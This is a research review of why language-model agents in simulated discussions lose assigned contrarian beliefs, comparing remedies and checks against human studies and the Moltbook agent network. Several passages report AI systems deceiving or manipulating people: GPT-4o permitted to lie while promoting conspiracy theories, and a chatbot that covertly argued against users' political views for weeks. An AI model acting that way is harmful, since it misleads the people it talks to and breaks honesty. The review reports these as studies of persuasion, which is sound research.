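All three methods preserved some disagreement, but agents who never heard from anyone else kept more, ending with a variance of 0.324. Private Anchor delayed the collapse by about one round, and its advantage over ordinary discussion shrank from 0.148 in the second round to 0.066 in the tenth.

The delay under Private Anchor also appeared only in what agents said publicly. Their private replies lost half their variance as quickly as opinions did in an ordinary discussion.

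This method makes contrarian beliefs last only one round longer, but each agent needs four model calls in the second round and five in every later round, instead of one. For 25 agents and ten rounds, that comes to 1,125 calls instead of 250. Role grounding needs no extra calls, and its results were not clearly different.

Order-balanced debate did best overall. None of its runs ended in complete agreement, compared with 21 ordinary runs. It also comes closest to the idea of a persuadable holdout, because it ignores changes that depend on the order of the arguments and challenges agents whose opinions have stopped changing. But it preserved a range of opinions better than it preserved strong ones. Among the groups that had ended in complete agreement at one end of the scale in ordinary runs, the typical distance from neutral fell from 1.00 to 0.54.

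The researchers caution that they didn't measure argument quality, so a method may simply make agents less responsive. Because the model that scored opinions also made decisions inside Private Anchor and order-balanced debate, its scores are not an independent check on either method.

The anchor follows the agent's current private opinion, not the belief the researchers originally assigned, so if that opinion drifts toward the model default, a high self-trust value protects the drifted opinion. Private Anchor could at best protect agents from their peers, but solo agents in this study also lost variance, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds. None of the four topics had an accepted view, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that denies a known fact would fare.

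### Training the model to hold the belief

Fine-tuning is a direct attempt to change the model's leanings. Taubenfeld and colleagues created the training data for their Republican version of Mistral without collecting any text from people. They wrote ten neutral questions about American politics and had the model generate 90 similar ones. An agent with a Republican background story then answered each question 20 times, giving 2,000 answers. Training Mistral 7B on these answers took less than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

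The researchers used the default agent, which has no party, to see how far the model had shifted. The table shows how serious a problem this agent considered racism at the end of a debate, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the model's scores on two general tests. The researchers trained a small set of added weights, and the rank controls how many there are.

| Version of Mistral | Seriousness of racism | Common-sense test | Knowledge test |
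|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 83.6% | 59.0% |
| Rank 16 | 5.1 | 81.8% | 57.6% |
| Rank 64 | 4.3 | 81.2% | 56.3% |
| Rank 128 | 2.5 | 79.7% | 54.3% |
| Rank 256 | 1.9 | 73.8% | 48.6% |
| Rank 8, with preference training | 0.4 | 81.4% | 57.0% |

With ordinary training, a bigger political shift came with a bigger loss of general ability. The last version, which had an extra stage that trained the model to prefer the Republican agent's answers to a Democratic agent's, avoided most of that loss. It also shifted furthest, so far that a simulated American with no stated party considered racism almost no problem.

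Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can make agents hold a viewpoint consistently, whereas the effect of a prompt wears off. Their results are stronger evidence that fine-tuning moves the model's default view. The Republican training also shifted the Democratic agents, because every agent in the debate ran on the same altered model. In terms of the fitted equations, the training changed the bias, b, for all of them. A contrarian agent on such a model may keep its belief, but agents that hold the accepted view may now drift away from it.

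The training answers also came from Mistral playing a Republican, so the model was trained on its own portrayal of Republican views. Brockers and colleagues instead used messages that people had posted on Telegram. They collected about 30,000 on climate change, used GPT-4o-mini to rate the opinion in each, and chose the 725 closest to each of the five points on their scale. They then trained five versions of Mixtral, one for each opinion, so every agent could run on a model that leaned toward its seeded belief.

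They measured the effect by fitting a separate bias for each starting opinion. This bias, or resting point, is the opinion an agent would approach if its partner had no influence. The table shows the resting points for the statement that climate change is an important issue to address. DolphinMixtral is a version of Mixtral that other developers trained to remove its alignment, the training that makes a model avoid certain answers.

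| Starting opinion | Original Mixtral | DolphinMixtral | Mixtral trained on Telegram messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (strongly disagree) | +1.29 | +0.89 | −0.28 |
| −1 | +1.47 | +0.93 | +1.10 |
| 0 | +1.72 | +1.71 | +1.24 |
| +1 | +1.95 | +1.55 | +1.44 |
| +2 (strongly agree) | +1.98 | +1.41 | +1.81 |

Only the agents trained on strong disagreement had a negative resting point. Strong deniers running on Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini had resting points between +1.4 and +2.0. Brockers and colleagues left Grok out of this comparison because its pull on the topic was too weak to locate a resting point. Removing the alignment training moved the deniers' resting point much less than the Telegram messages did, so reluctance to voice forbidden opinions can't be the whole reason deniers drift.

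Even the successful case was modest, because a resting point of −0.28 is close to neutral and the equation still predicts that a strong denier will lose most of its conviction. Agents trained on mild disagreement had a resting point of +1.10, well on the accepted side. Some of the messages rated −1 may have expressed doubts about climate policy more than about the importance of the problem, but the study doesn't test this.

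The trained agents could still respond to a partner. The fitted strength of the partner's influence rose from 0.045 for the original Mixtral to 0.119 for the trained versions, although it also faded faster over the conversation. Brockers and colleagues call the increase a trend and suggest that interaction becomes more visible once the model's bias no longer pulls every agent in the same direction. The pull toward the resting point also grew, from 0.20 to 0.39.

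Of these remedies, fine-tuning has the best evidence for producing a contrarian that keeps part of its belief and still responds to other agents. The evidence covers one topic, one model and pairs of agents that talked for five rounds. Brockers and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning makes it harder to tell the effects of interaction from quirks of the training messages. Chuang and colleagues proposed a related approach, fine-tuning agents on real human discussions.

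### Populations with more than one default

If each agent has its own default opinion, the group no longer has a single opinion to drift toward. A researcher can build such a group from separately trained versions of one model, as Brockers and colleagues did, or from different models. They note that different models vary in many ways besides their opinions, which makes comparisons less controlled. Mixing models can keep agents' stances different, as it did when Ko and Geiping paired Grok agents with agents running on other models.

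The equation with a bias term shows what different defaults can and can't do for a contrarian minority. Suppose that all agents hear one another equally and have no loyalty to their starting opinions. Let bᵢ be the default of agent i, k the weight on it and m the average of all the defaults. Each agent then settles at:

xᵢ = (1 − k) m + k bᵢ

Unless k is zero, agents with different defaults never fully agree. The equation has the same form as the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with the agent's default in place of its starting opinion. It describes an agent that moves toward the group during a discussion and returns to its default when left alone.

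But a minority can continue to differ from the majority and still come to hold the accepted view. In a group of seven strong supporters and three strong deniers of the climate statement, with the resting points of the trained Mixtral agents (+1.81 and −0.28), the average resting point is +1.18. If k is 0.2, the deniers settle at about +0.89, firmly on the accepted side. They would stay below zero only if k were greater than about 0.81, which would leave very little room for persuasion.

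If the deniers' resting point were −1.81, as firm as the supporters', they would stay below zero at any k above about 0.29. At k = 0.5 they would settle at −0.54, having lost much of their belief. A small contrarian group therefore needs a strongly contrarian default to keep its belief, and the Telegram training didn't produce one. This calculation extends results from pairs to a group of ten and assumes that the pull toward each default stays constant, though it faded in the experiments.

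## Checks against real people and deployed agents

Drift is a fault in a simulation only if real people would have kept more of their original opinions in the same conversations. Most experiments on agents can't show whether they would have, because there is no human group for comparison. A stronger check is to record people discussing a question, build an agent to represent each person, and see whether the agents' opinions change as the people's did.

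### Groups of four people and their copies

Chuang and colleagues did this in DEBATE, a benchmark they released in 2025 and revised in November 2026. Its data come from 2,788 people in the United States, who discussed 107 statements in 697 groups of four. The researchers took most of the statements from international surveys and chose ones that divide Americans, such as "Euthanasia can be justified" and "Angels are real". A few contradict the accepted view, such as the claim that the position of the planets at birth can influence personality, but on most there is no accepted view for an agent to drift toward.

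Each participant privately rated the group's statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and gave reasons. They then met the other three members one at a time. In each round, both partners wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes. At the end, everyone privately rated the statement again. The researchers know everything each person saw in the session before each message, which is rarely possible with discussions collected from social media.

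Each agent received one participant's demographic profile, opening rating, reasons and first post. The researchers tested the agents in two ways. In next-message prediction, an agent read the real conversation so far and wrote only the next message. In the full simulation, the agents wrote everything after the first posts, and their own messages became the history they read later. Only the full simulation resembles the experiments on drift, because in next-message prediction the agent keeps seeing what the participant really wrote, so small departures from that person's views can't build up.

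The table shows how the spread of opinions within a group changed in the full simulation. A more negative number means more convergence. For each model, the first figure is for the original version and the second is for a version fine-tuned on other groups' discussions.

| Opinions | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts, topics used in training | −0.085 | −0.179 → −0.106 | −0.326 → −0.145 | −0.348 → −0.118 |
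| Private ratings, topics used in training | −0.096 | −0.345 → −0.062 | −0.579 → −0.080 | −0.476 → −0.222 |
| Public posts, new topics | −0.113 | −0.101 → −0.083 | −0.458 → −0.265 | −0.556 → −0.252 |
| Private ratings, new topics | −0.081 | −0.468 → −0.116 | −0.673 → −0.298 | −0.624 → −0.201 |

People converged only slightly. In their private ratings, the original agents converged 3.6 to 8.3 times as much as the people they represented. No partner saw these ratings, so politeness can't fully explain the agents' agreement.

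The evidence from Llama's public posts is weaker. On the topics used in training, the difference in convergence between people and agents is smaller than either group's standard error (0.17 for people and 0.14 for agents), and on new topics the agents converged slightly less than people. Llama's private ratings are more convincing. When human raters scored a sample of 20 groups, private dispersion fell by 0.33 for Llama agents and 0.11 for people.

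One participant's case illustrates the averages. This person was certain that news organizations report poorly on government leaders, because billionaires own them. The participant's rating was still 1 after three chats, one of which included the remark "you are blind or a moron". The agent running on the original Llama also started at 1 but finished at 6, after long, courteous chats about watchdogs and fact-checkers. In one reply, it noted that it was assuming "my view got slightly shifted during the conversations with others". In this case, at least, the model seems to have treated changing its mind as part of the role, regardless of what its partners argued.

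### Why the agents agree too much

Chuang and colleagues checked several possible causes of the extra convergence. It remained when they changed how randomly the model chose its words, and the agents didn't wander off the topic much more than people did. Memory mattered more, because reminders of the opening rating and first post kept the agents' opinions apart. When the researchers removed these reminders from the prompts of GPT-4o-mini agents, convergence rose from 0.28 to 0.57 in public and from 0.32 to 0.59 in private.

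The researchers also link the problem to agents being too responsive to their partners. People tended to move toward their first partner's position, and the original Llama agents did so more strongly. But a return to the middle of the scale would produce much the same pattern. An agent that starts at 1 can only have a partner at 1 or higher, so if it moves to 3 for reasons unrelated to its partner, it will usually appear to have moved toward its partner. A no-discussion control would help separate these explanations, but none of the checks included one.

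People and the agents also moved in opposite directions on average. In a sample of 39 groups discussing seven topics, people's private ratings moved an average of 0.36 points toward disagreement with the statement, whereas those of the Llama agents moved 0.14 points toward agreement, so the agents were not just exaggerating what people do. They may have been moving toward the model's default, but the study doesn't compare their final ratings with the ratings the model gives without a persona.

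The human data also give a rough measure of how persistent people's opinions are. Chuang and colleagues fitted the averaging equation to the discussions and found that, in private, people gave 92.4% of the weight to their own previous opinion each round and 7.6% to their first partner's public position. At those weights, someone who starts at 1 and hears from a partner who stays at 6 would reach about 2.1 after three rounds.

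Even this equation overestimates how much people converge. In public, where the fitted weight on the partner was 14.3%, it predicted that dispersion would fall by 0.37, more than four times the actual fall. Real people probably also move away from their partners' opinions, which averaging can't represent, or change their ratings for unrelated reasons. Both keep a group's opinions apart.

### What fine-tuning on human discussions repaired

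DEBATE also tests the remedy that the researchers proposed after their GPT-3.5 experiments. Llama was trained on about 17,000 examples, each pairing what a participant had seen so far with the message that person wrote next.

Fine-tuning brought private convergence closer to the human level for all three models, including on topics absent from the training data. It also improved predictions about individuals. Llama's average error in predicting a person's final private rating fell from 1.81 points to 0.98, and from 1.82 to 1.04 on new topics. Agents with extreme opinions became more likely to keep them, as people do. In the discussion about news organizations, the fine-tuned agent ended at 1, like the person it represented.

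The improvement was less complete for the other two models. On new topics, fine-tuned Mistral agents still converged in private about 2.5 times as much as people did, and fine-tuned Qwen agents 3.7 times as much. All the models also still made larger errors in the full simulation than in next-message prediction, so a model that predicts single messages realistically can still produce an unrealistic discussion.

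Agents can also roughly match how much people converge on average without predicting which groups converge. On the topics used in training, fine-tuned Llama groups converged in private by an average of 0.062, close to the 0.096 for people. But the predicted change for a single group was wrong by an average of 0.56, several times the size of the typical change.

A simulation can also show low convergence without being realistic. If no agent ever changed a private rating, the change in dispersion would be zero, which is closer to the human figures than any of the original models came. A realistic simulation has to limit the changes in ratings and also get those changes right.

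The fine-tuned agents' conversations were sometimes poor too. In the second chat of the discussion about news organizations, three messages in a row repeated almost the same two sentences about Trump and the media. The agent kept its belief, perhaps partly because the chat contained so little that could have changed it.

The researchers also used examples from the test groups to choose which stage of training to keep, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new data. They report results for all topics together, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning helps an agent maintain a belief that contradicts known facts, such as the one about the planets.

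### How far conversation moves people

The DEBATE groups usually contained some disagreement, so they provide little evidence about what people do when everyone around them already agrees. The closest human counterpart to the same-party debates among agents is a UK experiment. Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, recruited Labour and Conservative supporters to discuss a new government policy on immigration and asylum. They randomly assigned each person to a single-party or mixed-party group. The discussions took place over Zoom and lasted 30 minutes, according to *Echo Chambers Polarize*, de Kleer's summary of the study for a political science association.

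Supporters of both parties ended up more polarized over the policy in single-party groups than in mixed groups. People in the single-party groups also became more hostile to the other party relative to their own, though this effect came mainly from Labour supporters. Agents in single-party debates, by contrast, became more moderate.

The contrast is somewhat indirect because Hobolt and colleagues compared single-party groups with mixed groups. Part of the gap could come from mixed groups growing more moderate rather than single-party groups growing more extreme. Hobolt and colleagues also cite experiments in which like-minded people became less polarized after discussions whose organizers encouraged respect and openness to other opinions. Language models tend to write as if given the same instructions, so a discussion among same-party agents may be closer to a moderated forum than to an ordinary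 political conversation. Moderation can therefore be realistic, but a simulation of ordinary partisans shouldn't produce it by default.

Other experiments measure how far a persuasive partner can move one person. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the conspiracy experiments described earlier, in which GPT-4o, with permission to lie, argued for or against a theory that each participant was unsure about. In the first experiment, which used a version without the model's usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The rise and the fall did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount.

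People therefore showed no clear average tendency to move toward the truth in this setting, even though 91% of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check. A tendency did appear when the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments: belief rose by 4.6 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 11.0 when it argued against one. The GPT-3.5 agents, by contrast, drifted away from false claims even when nobody had argued against those claims.

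The average participant started at 55 and so was still some way from certainty after either conversation. A few people changed as abruptly as agents do. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after a second that corrected the model's false claims. Beliefs shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of participants when the model argued against the theory and in 7% when it argued for it. A simulation is therefore plausible if some believers suddenly give in, but not if nearly all of them do.

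The new beliefs were easy to reverse. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving participants 5.8 points below where they had started. But the correction came immediately after the persuasive conversation, so this experiment can't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted without it.

Agents can also change more than people do when nobody discusses the topic. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier experiments with the same method had found almost no change among people who talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. Agents can lose much of their disagreement just by answering the same questions repeatedly. This change is stronger evidence of an artificial effect than the size of any change after an argument, because an argument can legitimately change a person's mind.

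### Covert hints and open arguments

In all these experiments, the organizers made people discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without this requirement. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they gave some participants a version that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued only when it could raise the policy naturally, and at most once per session. Others kept the ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

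Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But lack of exposure explains only part of the difference, and a passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. If the covert version affected only people who saw a mention, its effect on them would be about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.60), still only a sixth of the effect of the open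 conversation.

Velez and colleagues also measured persistence in a side experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and told some versions of it to present social media favorably. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101, or about 60% of the change, remained three weeks later. A measurement taken straight after the conversation would therefore overstate the lasting effect.

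The single open conversation is the part of this experiment most like a simulation, because it kept to one topic and the researchers measured opinions straight afterwards. The conspiracy experiments are similar, but their participants began uncertain, which makes them more like agents who meet a false claim without a seeded belief than agents told to believe one. The DEBATE discussions are the closest match overall, because the agents were given the human participants' opinions and followed the same procedure. The simulations covered so far include nothing like eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, and their agents rarely get to talk about other topics.

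### Agents on a public network

Moltbook, a social network similar to Reddit that opened in January 2026, comes closer to ordinary use. AI agents post, comment and vote there while people watch. People set up the agents for their own purposes, and no one assigns them a topic. If agents generally drift when they interact, we might expect to see it on Moltbook.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found almost no sign that agents influence one another. They measured the text similarity between posts and ran three tests:

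- **Change over time.** They split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half. The average meaning changed only modestly, and least for the most active agents. Agents moved in different directions and were no more likely to move toward the network's average than away from it.
- **Response to votes.** They checked whether an agent's next ten posts became more like its recent popular posts and less like its unpopular ones. The results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random.
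- **Response to other agents.** They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on, and the results largely matched those for random posts from the same day.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite. They followed 148,000 agents over the network's first month and compared their posts and comments with the persona descriptions on their profiles. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity to the persona fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. The later figure also includes the earlier days, so the later posts and comments alone must have been even less similar.

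The drop was larger around an agent's most popular post. Among 9,214 agents with a suitable description and enough posts, average similarity fell from 0.345 before that post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents moved away from their persona.

### How both results can hold

Feng and colleagues measure whether an agent moves away from its persona, while Li and colleagues measure whether it moves toward the agents it has talked to. An agent can do the first without the second. Suppose an agent is given a profile as an astronomy lover, and it writes about telescopes in its first week and more about software in its second. Feng and colleagues would record a move away from its persona. But if the agents it had talked to were discussing philosophy, Li and colleagues would find no move toward them.

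The first decline is also small enough to fit the "modest" change that Li and colleagues found. Most agents had never followed their personas closely, so for many of them low similarity is not a sign that they abandoned one. When Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the persona of a random agent, the median similarity was 0.49, only slightly below the first-day average of 0.509 for agents' own personas. Only 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments were clearly more similar to the agent's own persona than chance would explain.

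The findings about popular posts are harder to reconcile. Feng and colleagues conclude that social rewards draw agents away from their personas, while Li and colleagues found that votes had no effect on what agents wrote next. The second result is more convincing because Li and colleagues also shuffled the votes to see what would have happened to the scores if votes and content were unrelated. Feng and colleagues compared posts before and after one popular post without such a control, so their result also includes the effects of anything else that changed over time.

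One change was a craze for creating tokens. On February 9, 96% of the network's new posts were short pieces of code for a trading system called mbc-20, and such posts made up 57% of the month's total. An agent that joined in would suddenly appear to have abandoned its persona. Feng and colleagues selected agents for this comparison by description length and number of posts, not by type of post, so the craze may explain part of the decline.

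Neither study measures what agents believe, because the similarity scores, as in Reza's debates, mainly capture the subject of a text. An agent could reverse its opinion with little effect on its score, and a large change in score could mean only that the agent changed the subject.

### Why the network can't settle the question

Even a direct measure of opinion would be hard to interpret on Moltbook, because there is so little argument there. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the network's first 40 days. In that data, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and 85.6% of discussions contained no reply to a comment. A classifier trained on human debates detected no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, and disagreement in only 0.01%.

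The classifier probably missed some disagreement. Using another model, Feng and colleagues found open hostility between agents in 3.6% of comments on posts that were not hostile. Still, an agent that rarely meets a counterargument has little chance to show whether it would resist one, so Li and colleagues' results are weak evidence that agents hold firm opinions.

Memory raises a similar problem. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook agents, unlike most simulated ones, have no lasting memory between sessions, but Li and colleagues list memory as one of the network's features. Memory may vary between agents, since each runs on its owner's setup. This matters because an agent that forgets a conversation can't be influenced by it later.

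Moltbook's own instructions also shape what agents do. A typical agent downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the instructions and found that firm rules, such as limits on posting, changed behavior immediately. Agents ignored general advice, such as staying on topic, until it became a step in the checklist. If thousands of agents start writing differently in the same week, the cause may be a new checklist rather than anything the agents told one another.

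An agent's owner, who has to verify its account by email and with a post on X, can also rewrite its instructions at any time. Feng and colleagues cite an analysis of posting times that found people had started many of the network's viral trends. An apparent change of opinion could therefore come from an owner's edit, and an unchanging opinion from a fixed script.

Above all, nobody gave these agents seeded beliefs. A profile that mentions an interest in astronomy doesn't commit an agent to any disputed claim, so the agent has no contrarian belief to keep or lose. Researchers also usually don't know which model an agent runs on, so they can't compare its posts with that model's default. To test drift on a network like this, they would have to run some of the accounts themselves, give a random selection of them contrarian beliefs, and keep the instructions fixed. They would also need to ask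 the agents for their opinions in private, and ask the same questions of identical agents that never read the network.

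## What simulated conversations can show about persuasion

Drift matters most in practice to researchers who want to test a message, a moderation rule or a debunking campaign on simulated people before using it on real ones. In a hypothetical example, a researcher gives agents the belief that climate change is a hoax and scores their view of climate science from −2 (complete rejection) to +2 (complete acceptance). All the agents start at −2. One group reads a debunking campaign during its discussion and ends at +1.0. Another group has the same discussion without the campaign and ends at +0.8.

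Opinion moves 3.0 points in the group with the campaign and 2.8 points in the group without it, so the campaign's effect on these agents is 0.2 points. A researcher who ran only the first group and compared opinion before and after would estimate the effect at 3.0 points, which is fifteen times too high.

A simulation can overstate or understate the effect of a moderation rule. Suppose a platform uses one to test whether hiding posts that promote the hoax would reduce belief in it. If the agents drop the hoax after a few exchanges anyway, there is soon almost nothing to hide. The rule will seem to wipe out the belief if there is no control group, but useless if there is one, since the control agents drop the hoax too. Either way, the platform learns little about real users who go on believing and posting.

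### Why a control group is not enough

The 0.2 may be a fair estimate of the campaign's effect on the agents but a poor guide to its effect on people. One reason is that when many agents would drop the belief anyway, the campaign has few left to persuade. Suppose, in another invented example, that a campaign persuades half of those who would otherwise have kept the belief. If 10 of 100 people would have dropped it anyway, the campaign converts 45 of the other 90. If 90 of 100 agents would have dropped it anyway, the campaign converts only 5 of the other 10. The campaign is equally persuasive in both cases, but its measured effect is nine times larger among people.

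Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, call this remaining room "headroom" and give a real example, though not one about opinions. In a human experiment, groups of five discussed a problem that they could solve only by pooling facts that not every member had. Adding an AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned, out of a possible 30, by 2.9. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 played all five members, its groups mentioned 27.24 facts on average without a facilitator. The measured increase with a facilitator was 1.02, but even a perfect facilitator could have added only 2.76, so the simulation could not have matched the human result.

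The pull toward the model default also gradually undoes any change a campaign produces. In the equation that Probine and colleagues fitted to Llama agents discussing climate change, a shift shared by the whole group keeps about 67% of its size from one step to the next, so 14% is left after five steps. An effect measured immediately would therefore be about seven times as large as one measured five steps later. Changes in people's views can last longer. In the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 60% of the change remained after three weeks.

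Drift toward the model default can make messages against that default look more persuasive than messages for it. For the agents that have drifted to +0.8, a message supporting climate science can raise their score by at most 1.2 points, while a message supporting the hoax claim can lower it by up to 2.8. If each message closes a tenth of the gap between the agents' opinion and its own end of the scale, the first moves them by 0.12 and the second by 0.28. Disinformation then looks more than twice as powerful as correction. Among real deniers who are still near −2, the correction would have far more room to change opinions, and the disinformation would have almost none.

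However, a model that has learned many refutations of the hoax in training could resist a message promoting it more than a person would. If such a message fails in a simulation, the researcher can't easily tell whether the message was weak or the model was resistant.

The most serious problem is that the campaign may change how much the agents drift, and a control group removes only the drift that both groups share. A debunking text resembles the answers a model normally gives about climate change, so reading it may prompt the model to stop playing a denier. The controlled comparison would count this as persuasion. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that even when a model's mistakes average out to zero, an estimate can be badly wrong if the mistakes differ between the groups being compared. It cites a demonstration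 in which a model labeled data with 90% accuracy, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### When matching a human result proves little

A researcher might try to show that a simulation is trustworthy by using it to reproduce an experiment already done on people. If the human effect was small, as persuasion effects often are, a match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a simulation whose agents ignore the message completely will also match an effect close to zero.

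Shao and colleagues simulated a climate experiment with 4,003 Americans. Some of the participants had read that 79% of Americans want the country's residents to try to combat global warming. The message raised their intentions to express their views in public by only 0.007 standard deviations. The researchers built agents from the participants' own earlier answers. When the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, their intentions moved by 0.028, well within the margin of 0.1 that the researchers had set in advance. But a prediction of exactly zero would also have passed, and agents running on Qwen and Gemma passed even though their intentions fell slightly.

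The same message did change what people thought other Americans believed, by 0.351 standard deviations. The Sonnet agents moved by only 0.065, about a fifth as much. The agents that had underestimated public support the most also changed the most, which is a sensible pattern, but anyone using them to estimate the size of the effect would have gotten a figure that was far too low.

Shao and colleagues also reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions for a collection of 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 came within 0.2 standard deviations of the human result, allowing for statistical uncertainty, on 58 of the 156 effects they examined. Always predicting zero would have met that standard on 72, including 42 of the same 58. But GPT-4 wasn't just guessing, since it succeeded on 16 effects where predicting zero failed, and random error around zero would have produced only one or two such successes.

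### Which uses drift harms most

How much drift matters depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

| Use | Harm from drift | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting where opinion ends up | Severe | The end point may mostly reflect the model default |
| Studying polarization | Severe | Agents lose disagreements that people would keep |
| Ranking messages | Moderate to severe | Drift cancels out only if it is the same for every message |
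| Studying speed of spread | Moderate | Agents change their opinions at a different rate from people |
| Generating hypotheses | Mild | A study with people can catch the error |
| Testing how AI agents behave in groups | None in itself | Drift is part of the behavior under study |

Simulations of opinion change are more accurate over one round than over many. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read three Reddit comments on each of three topics, such as universal basic income, and say how their opinions had changed. Six models then simulated each person. When the prompt included the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant overall bias toward one side. All six failed when they also had to guess the starting opinions. In a simulation with many rounds, each round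 starts from the opinions the model produced in the previous one, and Pohl and colleagues warn that errors can build up this way even if the first round starts from real data.

These simulations are poor tools for research on polarization because the agents' drift removes the disagreement researchers need to observe. Most of the models in that study also gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. A proposal for calming a divided online forum could therefore seem to work only because the agents would have converged anyway. A control group would reveal the mistake, but the researcher would still lack the stubborn opponents needed to test the proposal.

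Ranking messages seems safer, because any drift that all the messages share cancels out, but the evidence is mixed. Pohl and colleagues asked people and models to rank the three comments by how convincing they were, and found almost no relation between each person's ranking and that of the matching agent. The average correlations ranged from −0.04 to +0.02, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But people also disagreed strongly with one another, so another person might have predicted an individual's ranking poorly too. The models tended to favor the same comments whatever character they played, so a simulation could produce a clear winner when real readers have no shared favorite.

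GPT-4 was much better at predicting average effects in the collection of survey experiments, with a correlation of 0.81 between its predictions and the human results. It predicted the relative sizes of effects better than their absolute sizes. When Shao and colleagues rescaled its predictions using the other experiments, the improvement in squared error over always predicting zero rose from 10% to 66%. Asking a model which message will work best on average may therefore be more useful than having it play hundreds of believers who argue with one another. Asking for a prediction also avoids drift, since there is no conversation.

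Simulations are more believable when they compare how fast a belief spreads in different networks than when they estimate the rates themselves. Yazici and colleagues could predict how quickly groups of agents would agree, but not what they would agree on. But Pohl and colleagues found that agents changed their opinions more often than people did, and usually in smaller steps. A simulated rumor could therefore spread through many slight shifts in opinion, whereas a real one might depend on a few people who change their minds completely.

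Using simulations to generate hypotheses or pilot a study carries less risk because real people will take part later. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes running a draft experiment on simulated participants and reading their reasoning to see whether different demographic groups understand a question the same way. Drift in the final answers matters little for this purpose. But it can still lead researchers to overlook hypotheses, particularly about why a minority refuses to change its mind, because the simulated minority may drift to the accepted view before it shows any behavior worth studying.

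When a study is about AI agents themselves, the agents don't have to represent people accurately. By planting false articles, for example, Yu and colleagues learned something about how agents with web search handle misinformation. The results may still depend on the model, prompts, memory and search tools, so these need to match the system people will actually use.

### The dispute over validity

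Supporters of simulation think problems like these can be solved. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists five: too little diversity, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, sycophancy, poor generalization to new situations, and "alienness", or humanlike results from unhumanlike processes. The paper recommends richer prompts, such as transcripts of long interviews with the person being simulated, and fine-tuning on social science data. It argues that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies and could later replace some complete studies.

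Their best evidence is a test on what appears to be the same collection of 70 survey experiments. After adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the effects, compared with 84% for ordinary people. This is impressive, but a model can predict survey responses well without being able to play a stubborn believer through twenty rounds of argument.

Anthis and colleagues also expect general progress in AI to help. The evidence so far is uneven. Pohl and colleagues found that larger models within a family usually made smaller errors about individuals, but newer and more capable models were not always better. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found no consistent improvement across model generations in how well agents kept their assigned opinions. The evidence is stronger for fine-tuning on human discussions, which brought the agents of Chuang and colleagues much closer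 to the human level of convergence.

Critics point out that researchers rarely validate these simulations. The published version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), covers 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact. For validation, fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether the conversations seemed believable, and another seven relied mainly on them. Some researchers had a language model judge how realistic the output was.

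Larooij and Törnberg argue that a check has to fit the purpose of the simulation. A researcher studying how a feed algorithm affects users should compare how agents and people share posts or form connections, since realistic writing offers little reassurance. By the same standard, a simulated debunking campaign needs evidence that simulated believers give up their beliefs about as often as real ones. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that a model may reproduce a well-known social pattern because its training data included the research describing it. Shao and colleagues tested for this and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the American climate experiment in all 20 attempts, although it could not reproduce the 79% figure.

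*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should limit their claims, because agents tend to behave like an "average persona" and so represent a varied society poorly. This limit is especially relevant here because contrarians are by definition far from the average.

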